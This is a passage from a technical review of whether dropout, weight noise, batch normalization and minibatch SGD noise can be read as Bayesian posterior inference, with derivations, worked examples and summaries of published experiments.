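Write the random parameters as $w = t(\phi, \varepsilon)$, where $\phi$ contains the numbers that training adjusts and $\varepsilon$ is noise whose distribution does not depend on them. For Gaussian weight noise, $t(\phi,\varepsilon) = m + s\varepsilon$. For dropout, $t$ multiplies the trained weights by a random mask. The data term is then $\sum_{j} \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\ell_j(t(\phi,\varepsilon))]$, which we call $D(\phi)$. To estimate its gradient, one picks $M$ random examples $j_1, \dots, j_M$ and computes

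$$\hat G = \frac{N}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \nabla_\phi\, \ell_{j_i}\big(t(\phi, \varepsilon_i)\big).$$

To prove that $\hat G$ is unbiased, take a single term of the sum. Its example is equally likely to be any of the $N$, and its noise is independent of that choice. Its average is therefore

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla_\phi\, \ell_j(t(\phi,\varepsilon))\big] = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla D(\phi).$$

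As in the earlier derivation, the equality moves the gradient outside the average over $\varepsilon$, which also requires a smooth enough loss. Kinks are allowed if the noise almost never lands on one. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the sum of the $M$ terms has average $\frac{M}{N}\nabla D(\phi)$, and multiplying by $N/M$ gives $\nabla D(\phi)$.

The proof allows any dependence between the noise of different examples, as long as each draw by itself has the right distribution. All $M$ examples may share one draw, or each may have its own. The proof also holds when the minibatch is sampled without replacement. However, the noise applied to an example must be independent of that example. Dropout and injected weight noise meet this condition, but batch normalization does not, because its noise comes from the examples themselves.

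Shekhovtsov and Flach describe perturbing the parameters for every input sample, but their formula has a single noise symbol with no index, which taken literally means one draw per minibatch. The estimate is unbiased either way, but its variance differs.

### The cost of sharing one draw

Kingma and colleagues worked out this variance. Let $L_i$ be the loss of the $i$-th example in the minibatch at its noisy parameters. If one draws the examples with replacement, then

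$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{N}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L_i\right] = N^2\left(\frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}[L_i] + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Cov}[L_i, L_j]\right).$$

The same algebra applies to each component of the gradient. If each example gets an independent noise draw, the covariance between examples is zero and the variance of the minibatch estimate falls as $1/M$. If all examples share a draw, the covariance equals the variance, over noise draws, of the average loss on the training set, so it is never negative. A draw that damages the network tends to raise the loss on all examples at once, and averaging over more examples does not remove this shared variation.

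Suppose that the variance per example is 1 and the covariance between examples is 0.1. A minibatch of 100 then has variance $(0.01 + 0.099)N^2 = 0.109N^2$ with a shared draw and $0.01N^2$ with independent draws. Increasing the minibatch to 1,000 lowers the variance to $0.001N^2$ with independent draws, but only to $0.101N^2$ with a shared draw. An estimate from 100 examples with a shared draw is about as precise as one from nine examples with independent draws.

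In the running example with 1,000 numbers and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the gradient for one number is $m + 0.1\varepsilon - y_i$. Its variance is about 1.01, and the gradients for two numbers that share a draw of $\varepsilon$ have covariance 0.01. With a minibatch of 100, sharing the draw therefore doubles the variance of the gradient, from $0.010N^2$ to $0.020N^2$.

### Cheap ways to get separate draws

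Giving every example its own noisy weights takes a lot of computation. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so a minibatch of $M$ examples needs $M$ million random numbers for that layer alone. The program must also multiply each example by a different matrix, which graphics processors do slowly.

The local reparameterization trick of Kingma and colleagues avoids this by drawing the activations directly. If the weights into a unit are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$, then the unit's activation for an input $a$ is also Gaussian:

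$$b \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_i a_i \mu_i,\; \sum_i a_i^2 \sigma_i^2\Big).$$

For example, with inputs 1 and 2, weight means 0.5 and −0.2 and weight standard deviations of 0.1, the activation has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.22. Each unit now needs one random number per example instead of a thousand. In their implementation, an epoch took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds with separate weight draws.

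The trick also gives lower variance than separate weight draws. Many combinations of weight noise produce the same activation, and therefore the same loss, but give different gradient estimates for the spread of an individual weight. Drawing the activation directly removes this variation. Kingma and colleagues measured the effect in a digit classifier with three hidden layers and minibatches of 1,000. The table gives the variance of the gradient in the top layer.

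| How the noise is drawn | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| One weight draw per minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 |
| One weight draw per example | 14,000 | 2,600 |
| Local reparameterization | 7,800 | 1,200 |
| No noise | 2,800 | 59 |

After 100 epochs, even the best noisy estimator has about twenty times the variance of the gradient without noise. By then the classifier makes few errors on the training data and the gradients of different examples are largely similar, so most of the remaining variance comes from the noise.

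Kingma and colleagues also measured gradient variance under Gaussian dropout that multiplies all the weights leaving a unit by the same random factor. In the top layer after 10 epochs, drawing the noise once for the whole minibatch gave more than ten times the variance of the usual method, which draws it separately for each example.

Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) note in *Flipout* that local reparameterization gives a biased gradient estimate in convolutional networks. A convolution applies the same weights at every position of an image, so one draw of the weights makes the activations at different positions vary together. Local reparameterization draws each activation separately, which loses this dependence, so it estimates the gradient of an objective with a different kind of noise.

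Flipout handles convolutional and recurrent networks as well. It requires that the perturbations of different weights be independent and symmetric around zero. The program draws one perturbation matrix $\widehat{\Delta W}$ for the whole minibatch and gives example $n$ the perturbation

$$\Delta W_n = \widehat{\Delta W} \circ r_n s_n^{\top},$$

where $r_n$ and $s_n$ are vectors of random signs and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Flipping the sign of a symmetric random number does not alter its distribution, so each $\Delta W_n$ has the right distribution by itself. This is all that the unbiasedness proof requires. The examples still share the magnitudes of the perturbations, and so their draws are not fully independent.

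The sign matrix has a simple product form, so the program can flip the signs of the inputs and outputs without building a separate weight matrix. A layer then needs two matrix multiplications instead of one. Wen and colleagues split the covariance of a shared draw into a part due to the sign vectors and a part due to $\widehat{\Delta W}$. Flipout removes the sign part, and the remaining part was negligible in the fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks they measured. With one shared draw, the variance stopped falling at minibatch sizes between 100 and 1,000. With Flipout, it fell as $1/M$ up to about 8,000, the largest size they tested. Training with minibatches of 8,192 took about a third as many steps, each with roughly twice the computation, for a speedup of about 1.5.

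### Weighting the KL term

The KL term does not depend on the data, so the factor $N/M$ must not multiply it. An unbiased estimate of the whole objective is

$$\frac{N}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ell_{j_i}\big(t(\phi,\varepsilon_i)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi\,\|\,p\big).$$

Most training programs minimize the average loss over the minibatch, which corresponds to dividing this expression by $N$ and gives the KL term a weight of $1/N$. A program that sums the losses instead needs a weight of $M/N$, one over the number of minibatches per epoch. With 1,000 examples and minibatches of 100, the correct weights are 0.001 for the average and 0.1 for the sum. Using 0.1 with the average makes the KL term count 100 times too heavily. The minibatch gradient is then an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a different objective, whose optimal $q$ lies closer to the prior.

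The KL term need not have the same weight in every step. Blundell and colleagues had good results when they weighted it most heavily at the start of each epoch, giving minibatch $i$ of $B$ the share $2^{B-i}/(2^B - 1)$. With ten minibatches, the first gets about half of the KL term and the last about a thousandth. The shares add up to one, so for fixed parameters the minibatch losses over an epoch add up to the full objective. But the parameters change during the epoch, and a single step no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the objective's gradient.

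Blundell and colleagues also estimate the KL term, by evaluating $\log q(w) - \log p(w)$ at the weights they have just drawn. This estimate is unbiased and allows priors for which the KL divergence has no formula. When a formula did exist, using it worked neither better nor worse.

The number of training examples, $N$, is sometimes unclear. Shekhovtsov and Flach trained a network to outline cells in microscope images, using only 20 annotated images and many random deformations of them. Each image contains many classified pixels and each deformation yields a new image, so they had no clear value for $N$. They set the weight of the KL term to 0.1 per classified pixel, as though the deformations made each pixel count as ten examples.

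### Three claims about batch normalization

In batch normalization, each example contributes to the mean and standard deviation that normalize it. In a fully connected layer with a minibatch of 32, an activation two standard deviations above the population mean raises the expected batch mean by $2/32$, or 0.06 standard deviations. The batch mean varies randomly with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{32}$, or 0.18 in the same units. The noise therefore depends on the example, which shifts the batch mean by about a third of the noise's size.

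Teye and colleagues state that minibatch sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the variational objective. This is true for any fixed $q$ whose draws are independent of the examples, but they apply it to batch statistics, which depend on the examples. Their argument about many epochs concerns the fact that the whole minibatch shares one draw, which by the proof above affects only the variance. The more serious problem is that each example influences its own batch statistics and so has a slightly different $q$. More epochs do not remove this dependence, although it weakens as the minibatch grows. Even without it, the gradient would be unbiased for the full variational objective only where weight decay matches the KL term.

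Atanov and colleagues include the dependence in their objective. They define

$$\mathcal{L}_{BN}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{B_{\setminus i}}\big[\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, \mu(B), \sigma(B)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over the other examples $B_{\setminus i}$ that happen to share a minibatch with example $i$. The batch statistics depend on the weights, but the random choice of minibatch does not. One can therefore move the gradient inside the average and differentiate through the statistics, as backpropagation does in a batch normalization layer. It follows that the minibatch gradient is exactly unbiased for $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{BN}$, without any assumption of large minibatches or Gaussian activations.

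The objective $\mathcal{L}_{BN}$ is the lower bound on the log-likelihood described earlier, without a KL term. Atanov and colleagues end their proof by calling the gradient unbiased for the log-likelihood, but their derivation shows this only for the bound. The bound also changes with the minibatch size, because the distribution of the statistics does, so training the same network with minibatches of 32 and 256 maximizes different functions.

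Mukhoti, Dokania and colleagues (2020) make a third claim in *On Batch Normalisation for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, that adding batch normalization to a network trained with dropout or Gaussian weight noise does not change the optimum of the variational objective. They mean the objective computed on the entire dataset, where the batch statistics equal the population statistics. They infer that the minibatch objective is an unbiased estimate of this full-dataset objective because the running averages of the batch statistics converge to the population values during training.

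This inference fails for two reasons. The network uses the running averages only at test time, while the training loss uses the statistics of the current minibatch. The loss is also a nonlinear function of those statistics, so its average over random statistics generally differs from its value at the average statistics.

A small regression problem shows the size of the error. Let $h$ be an activation with mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset, and let the target be $y = a h$. The network normalizes $h$ and multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$. With population statistics, the average of half the squared error is $\frac{1}{2}(\gamma - a)^2$, and the best scale is $\gamma = a$. With batch statistics, the prediction for example $i$ is $\gamma(h_i - \bar h)/S$, where $\bar h$ and $S$ are the minibatch mean and standard deviation. Averaging over the minibatch and then over random minibatches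 gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\gamma^2 - 2a\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[S] + a^2\big),$$

which is lowest at $\gamma = a\,\mathbb{E}[S]$. The batch standard deviation underestimates the population value on average, so $\mathbb{E}[S]$ is less than 1. For Gaussian activations it is 0.976 with minibatches of 32 and 0.564 with minibatches of 2. (In a minibatch of two, the normalized values are always $+1$ and $-1$, whatever the activations were.) The optimum does move, although at ordinary minibatch sizes it moves only a little.

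In *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result for a single layer with rectified linear units. They treated the batch statistics as Gaussian noise and found that the expected training loss is approximately the loss with population statistics plus a penalty on $\gamma^2$, with strength proportional to $1/M$. The claim of Mukhoti and colleagues therefore becomes accurate for large minibatches, where batch normalization adds almost no noise.

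Minimizing the full-dataset objective itself requires other methods. *Revisit Batch Normalization* (2018) writes that objective as a nested composition in which every layer depends on averages over the whole dataset. It proposes a training method that extends compositional optimization algorithms, which are designed for averages inside nonlinear functions.

### Unbiased gradients and distance from the posterior

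Suppose that all the conditions hold and the gradient is exactly unbiased for the variational objective. This still does not mean that $q$ is close to the posterior. In the running example, the gradient for one number is $m + s\varepsilon - y_i$, and the noise term averages to zero for every value of $s$. With weight decay that matches the prior and a suitably declining learning rate, training converges to the posterior mean whatever the size of the noise. The KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior, however, depends heavily on that size:

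| Noise standard deviation $s$ | KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.95 |
| 0.032 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 497 |

All four training runs have unbiased gradients and find the best $q$ of their width. Because the gradients are unbiased, the steps follow the slope of the objective on average, but the family of distributions and the chosen width determine how close the best $q$ is to the posterior.

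The gradient with respect to $s$ also has an unbiased estimate, $\frac{N}{M}\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\ell_{j_i}'(m + s\varepsilon_i)$, which averages to $Ns$ in the example. Adding the derivative of the KL term, $s - 1/s$, and setting the total to zero gives $s = 1/\sqrt{1{,}001}$, the exact posterior width of 0.032. Blundell and colleagues point out that this estimate needs only the usual backpropagated gradient, rescaled by the noise.

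## The argument that minibatch noise samples a posterior

The variational argument concerns noise in the parameters at which the program computes the loss. A second argument needs no such noise. It starts from the stationary distribution that minibatch sampling gives the stored weights. If this distribution resembles the posterior, weights saved late in an ordinary training run are approximate posterior samples. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei worked out when this happens in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016), and their longer paper, *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), extends the analysis to momentum and to averages of the weights.

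### The stationary distribution of SGD

Let $\bar L(w)$ be the average training loss per example, including weight decay that expresses the prior, so that the posterior is proportional to $e^{-N\bar L(w)}$. SGD with learning rate $\eta$ and minibatches of $M$ examples makes the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\hat g(w_t),$$

where $\hat g$ is the average gradient of the minibatch. Mandt and colleagues make four assumptions:

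1. The minibatch gradient is the full gradient plus Gaussian noise with covariance $C/M$, where $C$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples.
2. $C$ is constant in the region where the weights move.
3. The steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion.
4. The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl, $\bar L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} w^\top A w$, with $w$ measured from the minimum. The matrix $A$ contains the curvatures, all of them positive.

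The weights then follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a particle on a spring that receives random kicks. Its stationary distribution is a Gaussian centred on the minimum. For one parameter, a simple balance gives the variance $\Sigma$. In each step, the pull towards the minimum removes about $2\eta A\Sigma$ from the variance and the minibatch noise adds $\eta^2 C/M$. The variance stops changing when these are equal, at $\Sigma = \eta C/(2MA)$. For many parameters, the same balance is a matrix equation:

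$$\Sigma A + A\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{M}\,C$$

A larger learning rate therefore widens the distribution, and a larger minibatch narrows it. Momentum changes only the overall scale of the covariance. If each step retains 90 per cent of the previous one, the covariance is ten times as large as it would be without momentum at the same learning rate.

### The learning rate closest to the posterior

Under the fourth assumption the posterior is also Gaussian, with the same centre and covariance $A^{-1}/N$. For $d$ parameters, the KL divergence from the stationary distribution to the posterior is

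$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\eta N}{4M}\,\mathrm{Tr}(C) - \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{\eta}{M} + \text{const},$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(C)$ is the sum of the gradient variances of all parameters. The first term grows with the learning rate and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value:

$$\eta^* = \frac{2M}{N}\cdot\frac{d}{\mathrm{Tr}(C)}$$

Choosing the learning rate this way is a kind of variational learning in which $q$ is the stationary distribution and $\eta$ is its only adjustable setting.

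Adjusting one setting can correct the size of $q$ but not its shape. If the data come from the model and $N$ is large, the covariance $C$ equals the curvature $A$, and the matrix equation gives $\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2M} I$. The SGD iterates then spread equally in all directions, whatever the shape of the posterior.

Suppose a model has two parameters with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and that $N = 1{,}000$ and $M = 10$. The posterior variances are 0.001 and 0.1. The best learning rate is 0.040, which gives SGD a variance of 0.002 in both directions. This is twice the posterior variance of the first parameter, which the data determine well, but one fiftieth of that of the second, so the error is worse for the parameter with more epistemic uncertainty.

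Mandt and colleagues remove this error by replacing the learning rate with the matrix $\frac{2M}{N}C^{-1}$. Under their assumptions, SGD then samples the exact posterior. The matrix has $d^2$ entries, or a trillion for a million weights, so in large models it is practical to use only the diagonal, which gives each parameter its own learning rate.

They tested the three versions on linear regression for wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features) and protein structure (45,730 examples, 8 features), and on logistic regression for skin detection (245,057 examples, 3 features). For comparison, they ran stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to each SGD step to sample the posterior, and variational learning with a Gaussian $q$. The table gives estimated KL divergences from each method's distribution to the posterior.

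| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, one learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, one learning rate per parameter | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full matrix | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| SGLD | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian variational learning | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

With the full matrix, SGD came close to the posterior on all three datasets. With one learning rate it did better than variational learning on two of them, but on the protein data its divergence was twice as large. On the skin data, separate learning rates did worse than a single one. This cannot happen if the theory's assumptions hold and the estimates of $C$ are accurate, because a single rate is a special case of separate rates. All three models are regressions, not neural networks. They are favourable cases because they have a handful of parameters and a single minimum, which makes the quadratic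 assumption exact or nearly so.

### The running example with minibatches of ten

In the running example with 1,000 numbers, the gradient for one number is $w - y_i$ plus a small weight-decay term. Its variance over the data is 1, so $C = 1$, and the curvature is $A = 1.001$. With minibatches of 10, the best learning rate is $2 \cdot 10/1{,}000 = 0.02$. The stationary variance is then $0.02/20.02 = 1/1{,}001$, which equals the posterior variance.

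For this model one can also drop the assumption of continuous motion. The exact variance for finite steps is

$$\Sigma = \frac{\eta\, C}{MA\,(2 - \eta A)},$$

which at a learning rate of 0.02 exceeds the posterior variance by one per cent. At a learning rate of 0.1 it is 0.00526, about 5.3 times the posterior variance, and the standard deviation is 0.073 instead of 0.032. If the posterior mean is 0.1, the probability that $w$ is negative rises to 8 per cent. As with injected noise of standard deviation 0.1, predictions hardly change, so someone who tunes the learning rate for test loss has little reason to settle on 0.02.

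These figures assume that every minibatch is a fresh random draw. Most training programs instead shuffle the data once per epoch and go through them in order, so the noise sums to zero over each epoch and later minibatches partly cancel the noise from earlier ones. With this shuffling, the variance in the running example at a learning rate of 0.02 rises and falls within each epoch, between about a quarter and three fifths of the posterior variance.

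Mandt and colleagues also propose averaging the weights over each pass through the data and using each average as one posterior sample. If the data come from the model and the learning rate is large enough, these averages have approximately the posterior covariance in every direction, without a preconditioning matrix. In the running example, averages over 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 have about 0.9 times the posterior variance. But this method also depends on drawing each minibatch independently. With shuffled epochs, the averages have less than a tenth of the posterior variance.

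### How the claim differs from the one about injected noise

With injected noise, $q$ is a distribution around one stored set of weights, and the noise setting determines its width. Minibatch noise changes the stored weights themselves, so $q$ is the distribution of their values over many steps. The learning rate, the minibatch size, the curvature and the differences between examples determine its width.

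With injected noise, the learning rate should shrink towards zero, because the centre converges to the best one only then. But in the sampling argument, shrinking the learning rate to zero makes $q$ collapse onto the minimum. Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so the finished network may retain almost none of the spread that the sampling argument relies on.

The variational argument equates two gradients, and this equality holds from the first step of training. The sampling argument describes long-run behavior, so it applies only once the distribution of the weights no longer depends on their starting point. To use the sampling argument for prediction, one saves the weights at several late steps, far enough apart to be nearly independent. In the running example, at a learning rate of 0.02, weights saved 50 steps apart still have a correlation of 0.36.

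Training with injected noise produces both kinds of spread, and each argument describes only one of them. In the running example, if each training example gets its own weight noise of standard deviation 0.1 and the learning rate stays at 0.02, the centre wanders with variance 0.001 and the injected noise adds 0.01.

### Temperature

If SGD's distribution over parameters has the same shape as the posterior but the wrong scale, a single number, the temperature $T$, describes the error. A distribution at temperature $T$ is proportional to $e^{-N\bar L(w)/T}$. This is the posterior when $T = 1$ and otherwise a tempered posterior, in which the log-likelihood and the log-prior are both multiplied by $1/T$.

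Smith, Duckworth and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space*, proved such a result for natural gradient descent. This method multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly each parameter affects the network's predictions. If the predictions on the training set approach the true probabilities of the labels, the Fisher information approaches the covariance $C$. The inverse then corrects the shape of the noise, as the full matrix of Mandt and colleagues does. Near a minimum, with a very small learning rate and minibatches that are large but much smaller than the dataset, the weights sample the posterior at temperature

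$$T = \frac{\eta N}{2M}.$$

In the running example the Fisher information is 1, so natural gradient descent and ordinary SGD are the same. A learning rate of 0.02 gives $T = 1$, and a rate of 0.1 gives $T = 5$. Correcting for finite steps raises the latter to the factor of 5.3.

Smith and colleagues first checked the formula on logistic regression with two inputs and 1,000 examples. At the minibatch size that the formula gives for $T = 1$, the spread of the weights closely matched a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. They then trained a network with 40 hidden units on reduced images of digits and averaged its predictions over 500 weight settings from late in training. The test loss of the averaged predictions was lowest at a minibatch size of 64 with 1,024 training examples and at 256 with 4,096, the sizes for which $T = 1$. With 16,384 examples, the test loss was almost flat around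 its minimum.

In a convolutional network with 3,490 weights, the test loss rose rapidly once $T$ exceeded 1. This experiment is weaker evidence because each run started from weights trained on the complete digit dataset, including examples outside the smaller training sets under study. A minimum of the test loss near $T = 1$ is also only indirect evidence that the weights sample a posterior. The test loss measures predictions, and in the running example these depend little on the width of $q$.

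### Uneven noise

Plain SGD lacks the correction that natural gradient descent applies, so the shape of its noise matters. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles for Deep Networks*, examined what it does to the stationary distribution. They define a potential directly from that distribution,

$$\Phi(w) = -\frac{\eta}{2M}\log q(w),$$

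and prove that SGD, treated as continuous motion, steadily lowers

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\Phi(w)] - \frac{\eta}{2M}\,H(q),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the distribution over weights. This has the form of a variational objective with a uniform prior, hence the first half of their title.

The theorem alone means little for Bayesian learning, because the quantity that falls is proportional to the KL divergence from the current distribution to the stationary one, and this divergence falls in any random process of this kind. The comparison of $\Phi$ with the training loss is more important. The two are equal only if the gradient noise has the same size in every direction and at every parameter value. Otherwise, SGD performs variational inference for a different loss from the one chosen for training.

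In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, $\Phi$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which curves equally in both directions, although the loss curves 100 times more in one direction than in the other. This potential expresses the equal spread found earlier.

The second half of the title refers to the weights circulating in closed loops. This happens when the directions of strong noise do not line up with those of strong curvature, because the random kicks and the pull towards the minimum then do not cancel. Chaudhari and Soatto attribute the loops to uneven noise in general, but in a quadratic bowl uneven noise is not sufficient. If the noise and curvature have the same axes, each direction is a separate one-dimensional process and no loops occur.

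Minibatch noise fails to sample the posterior because $\Phi$ differs from the loss. The circulation does no harm, since it leaves the stationary distribution unchanged. Some sampling methods deliberately add a circulating force to speed up convergence.

Chaudhari and Soatto measured how uneven the noise is in practice by computing its covariance $C$ for small convolutional and fully connected image classifiers. The rank of $C$, which is the number of directions with appreciable noise, was between 0.3 and 2 per cent of the number of weights. The covariance changed little from 20 per cent of the way through training to the end, which supports the second assumption of Mandt and colleagues. But Mandt and colleagues also require noise in every direction for their analysis, and they suggest adding a little artificial noise if some directions have none.

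The covariance of the gradient noise cannot have full rank in a network with more weights than training examples, because $N$ gradients can vary in at most $N - 1$ directions. If no example's loss changes along a direction, there is no gradient noise in that direction, and weight decay pulls the weights to a single value there. The data contain no information about this direction, so the posterior is as wide as the prior, while the distribution of SGD's weights has zero width.

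The evidence for loops is less clear. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on digits of $7 \times 7$ pixels for 100,000 epochs and recorded its weights after each one. The movements contained slow periodic components, and the weights remained correlated over very long intervals. Slow drift along an almost flat direction would also produce these patterns, and the full gradient was still falling, by about a factor of three over the run. The experiment shows that the weights do not jitter independently around a minimum, but it cannot show whether they were moving in loops or had not finished training.

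Later work has largely accepted the objection. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) say that SGD noise depends on both direction and position. They conclude that the weights generally reach a steady state with persistent currents, which no single temperature can describe. They also report a dispute about the first assumption. Several studies found more extreme gradient values than a Gaussian distribution would produce, but researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation for language models is that some words are far more frequent than others.

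Explicit formulas tend to require assuming equal noise in all directions, which is the simplification the objection is about. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) uses this assumption to derive stationary distributions for networks whose loss stays the same when the weights are rescaled.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) still describes SGD with small steps as sampling a tempered posterior. It assumes uniform sampling, minibatches much smaller than the dataset and a gradient covariance that varies slowly. These conditions are too weak to guarantee that result. In the example with two curvatures, the covariance is constant, but SGD's distribution has two equal variances, and no temperature makes the posterior's variances of 0.001 and 0.1 equal.

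### Degenerate minima

The fourth assumption, that the loss is a quadratic bowl with positive curvature in every direction, fails in neural networks because many different weight settings compute the same function. The minima therefore form connected valleys. These minima are degenerate, meaning that the loss is flat in some direction.

A small change to the running example produces such a valley. Let the network have two parameters $u$ and $v$ and predict the product $uv$. Every point on the curve $uv = \bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the mean of the data, fits equally well. The posterior spreads along this curve as far as the prior allows. SGD behaves differently. If $r$ is the average error on a minibatch, then the step without weight decay is $u \to u - \eta r v$ and $v \to v - \eta r u$, and multiplying out gives

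$$u^2 - v^2 \;\to\; (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,(u^2 - v^2).$$

The difference between $u^2$ and $v^2$ shrinks at every step. With a learning rate of 0.02 and minibatches of 10, it halves roughly every 170 epochs, until $u$ and $v$ have equal size. Weight decay speeds this up. SGD therefore ends at a point in the valley, while the posterior covers all of it.

The drift also affects the spread across the valley, because a gradient step changes $uv$ in proportion to $u^2 + v^2$. If $\bar y = 0.1$, the variance of $uv$ is close to the posterior variance at $u = 1$, $v = 0.1$, but only about a fifth of it once $u$ and $v$ are equal. The temperature thus depends on where in the valley the weights are, even though the learning rate and minibatch size are constant.

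Lack of spread along this valley does not harm predictions, because every point in it gives the same prediction. It does harm them when the training loss is flat along a direction but moving in that direction changes the output for other inputs, which is the case epistemic uncertainty is supposed to cover.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, solved a larger model of this kind. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, so it can express only linear functions but has many degenerate minima. They tracked how strongly the network had learned each component of a target matrix. If the labels contain no noise, the gradient noise vanishes once a component is fully learned, and the stationary distribution of that component's strength is a single point, as it would be without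 minibatch noise. If the labels are noisy, the distribution is approximately Gaussian with a variance proportional to $\eta/M$. In simulations, the strength of the largest component concentrated at the target value without label noise and spread around it with label noise.

Their network receives new data at every step, so there is no fixed dataset to define a posterior for comparison. But the same mechanism applies when the dataset is fixed. A network that fits every training example exactly has a zero gradient on every minibatch, so its weights stop moving whatever the learning rate. Classifiers approach this state as their errors disappear. This is why, in the digit classifier of Kingma and colleagues, the gradient variance without parameter noise had almost vanished by the end of training.

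### A posterior limited by what SGD can reach

A weaker form of the Bayesian reading may survive degenerate minima. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that SGD late in training resembles diffusion through a porous material, where the shape of the pores limits how far a particle can travel. They describe this shape with the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$. For a quadratic bowl with $d$ parameters, $\lambda$ is $d/2$, and for a degenerate minimum it is smaller. In the example with the product $uv$, it is $1/2$ instead of 1. A second number, the spectral dimension $d_s$, measures how fast the region SGD has visited grows with time.

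From these they derive a local stationary distribution

$$q(w) \propto e^{-\bar L(w)/D_\xi}, \qquad D_\xi = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s},$$

where $\xi$ is the length scale at which one averages over the details of the loss surface. This is a tempered version of the posterior, with a temperature that depends on the local value of $\lambda$. SGD prefers some regions more strongly than a Bayesian would because it cannot easily reach the others.

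Part of the support comes from how far weights travel in long training runs. In ordinary Brownian motion, the distance grows as the square root of time, an exponent of 0.5. The exponents were between 0.32 and 0.49 in three small language models. In image classifiers they were between 0.001 and 0.004, so the weights had practically stopped moving.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the link to the posterior more directly on a toy problem with two interleaved half-circles of points. They trained many identical small networks with SGD, used SGLD as a stand-in for the exact posterior, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD solutions fell in one cluster more often than posterior samples did. After they corrected for the tempering, the KL divergence between the two sets of cluster frequencies was 0.009.

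The agreement is close, but they chose the scale $\xi$ by comparing the theory with the observed SGD solutions, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting. The derivation also replaces the uneven noise with a single local number, which they justify for large minibatches late in training. It therefore answers the objection about degenerate minima but largely assumes away the one about uneven noise. They leave steady states with circulating currents to future work, and the theory does not yet cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

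Their experiment examined the distribution of end points across many separate training runs, whereas the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck argument of Mandt and colleagues concerns the successive weights of one run around one minimum. A single run can take extremely long to cross from one minimum to another, so its late weights may represent only one of the clusters. Even if the cluster frequencies match the posterior, estimating them requires training many networks.

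## The argument that training noise is a regularizer, not a posterior

Most people who train with dropout or batch normalization want better accuracy and never draw a posterior sample. Sceptics of the Bayesian reading think this purpose is enough to explain the noise. They regard it as a regularizer, a way to reduce overfitting, and say its size reflects what worked in practice, not the uncertainty that remains given the data. They add that the same training loss is consistent with a model in which the noise does not represent uncertainty about the parameters, and that some published links between dropout and variational learning are mathematically unsound.

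### Noise as a penalty on curvature

Let $\bar L(w)$ be the average training loss, and let $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent for each parameter. For small noise, the loss at the perturbed parameters is approximately

$$\bar L(w+\varepsilon) \approx \bar L(w) + \varepsilon^\top \nabla \bar L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H\,\varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Averaging over the noise removes the linear term, because the noise has mean zero. In the quadratic term, the product of the noise on two different parameters also averages to zero, while the square of the noise on one parameter averages to $\sigma^2$. What remains is

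$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar L(w+\varepsilon)\big] \approx \bar L(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvatures of the loss along the individual parameters. Training with weight noise therefore minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on curvature, which favours flat minima over sharp ones. The derivation uses no prior and no posterior. *PRISM* (2026) repeats the derivation for noise on a language model's embedding vectors, which is meant to make the text more varied. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) traces the use of weight noise as a regularizer back to a 1996 paper by An.

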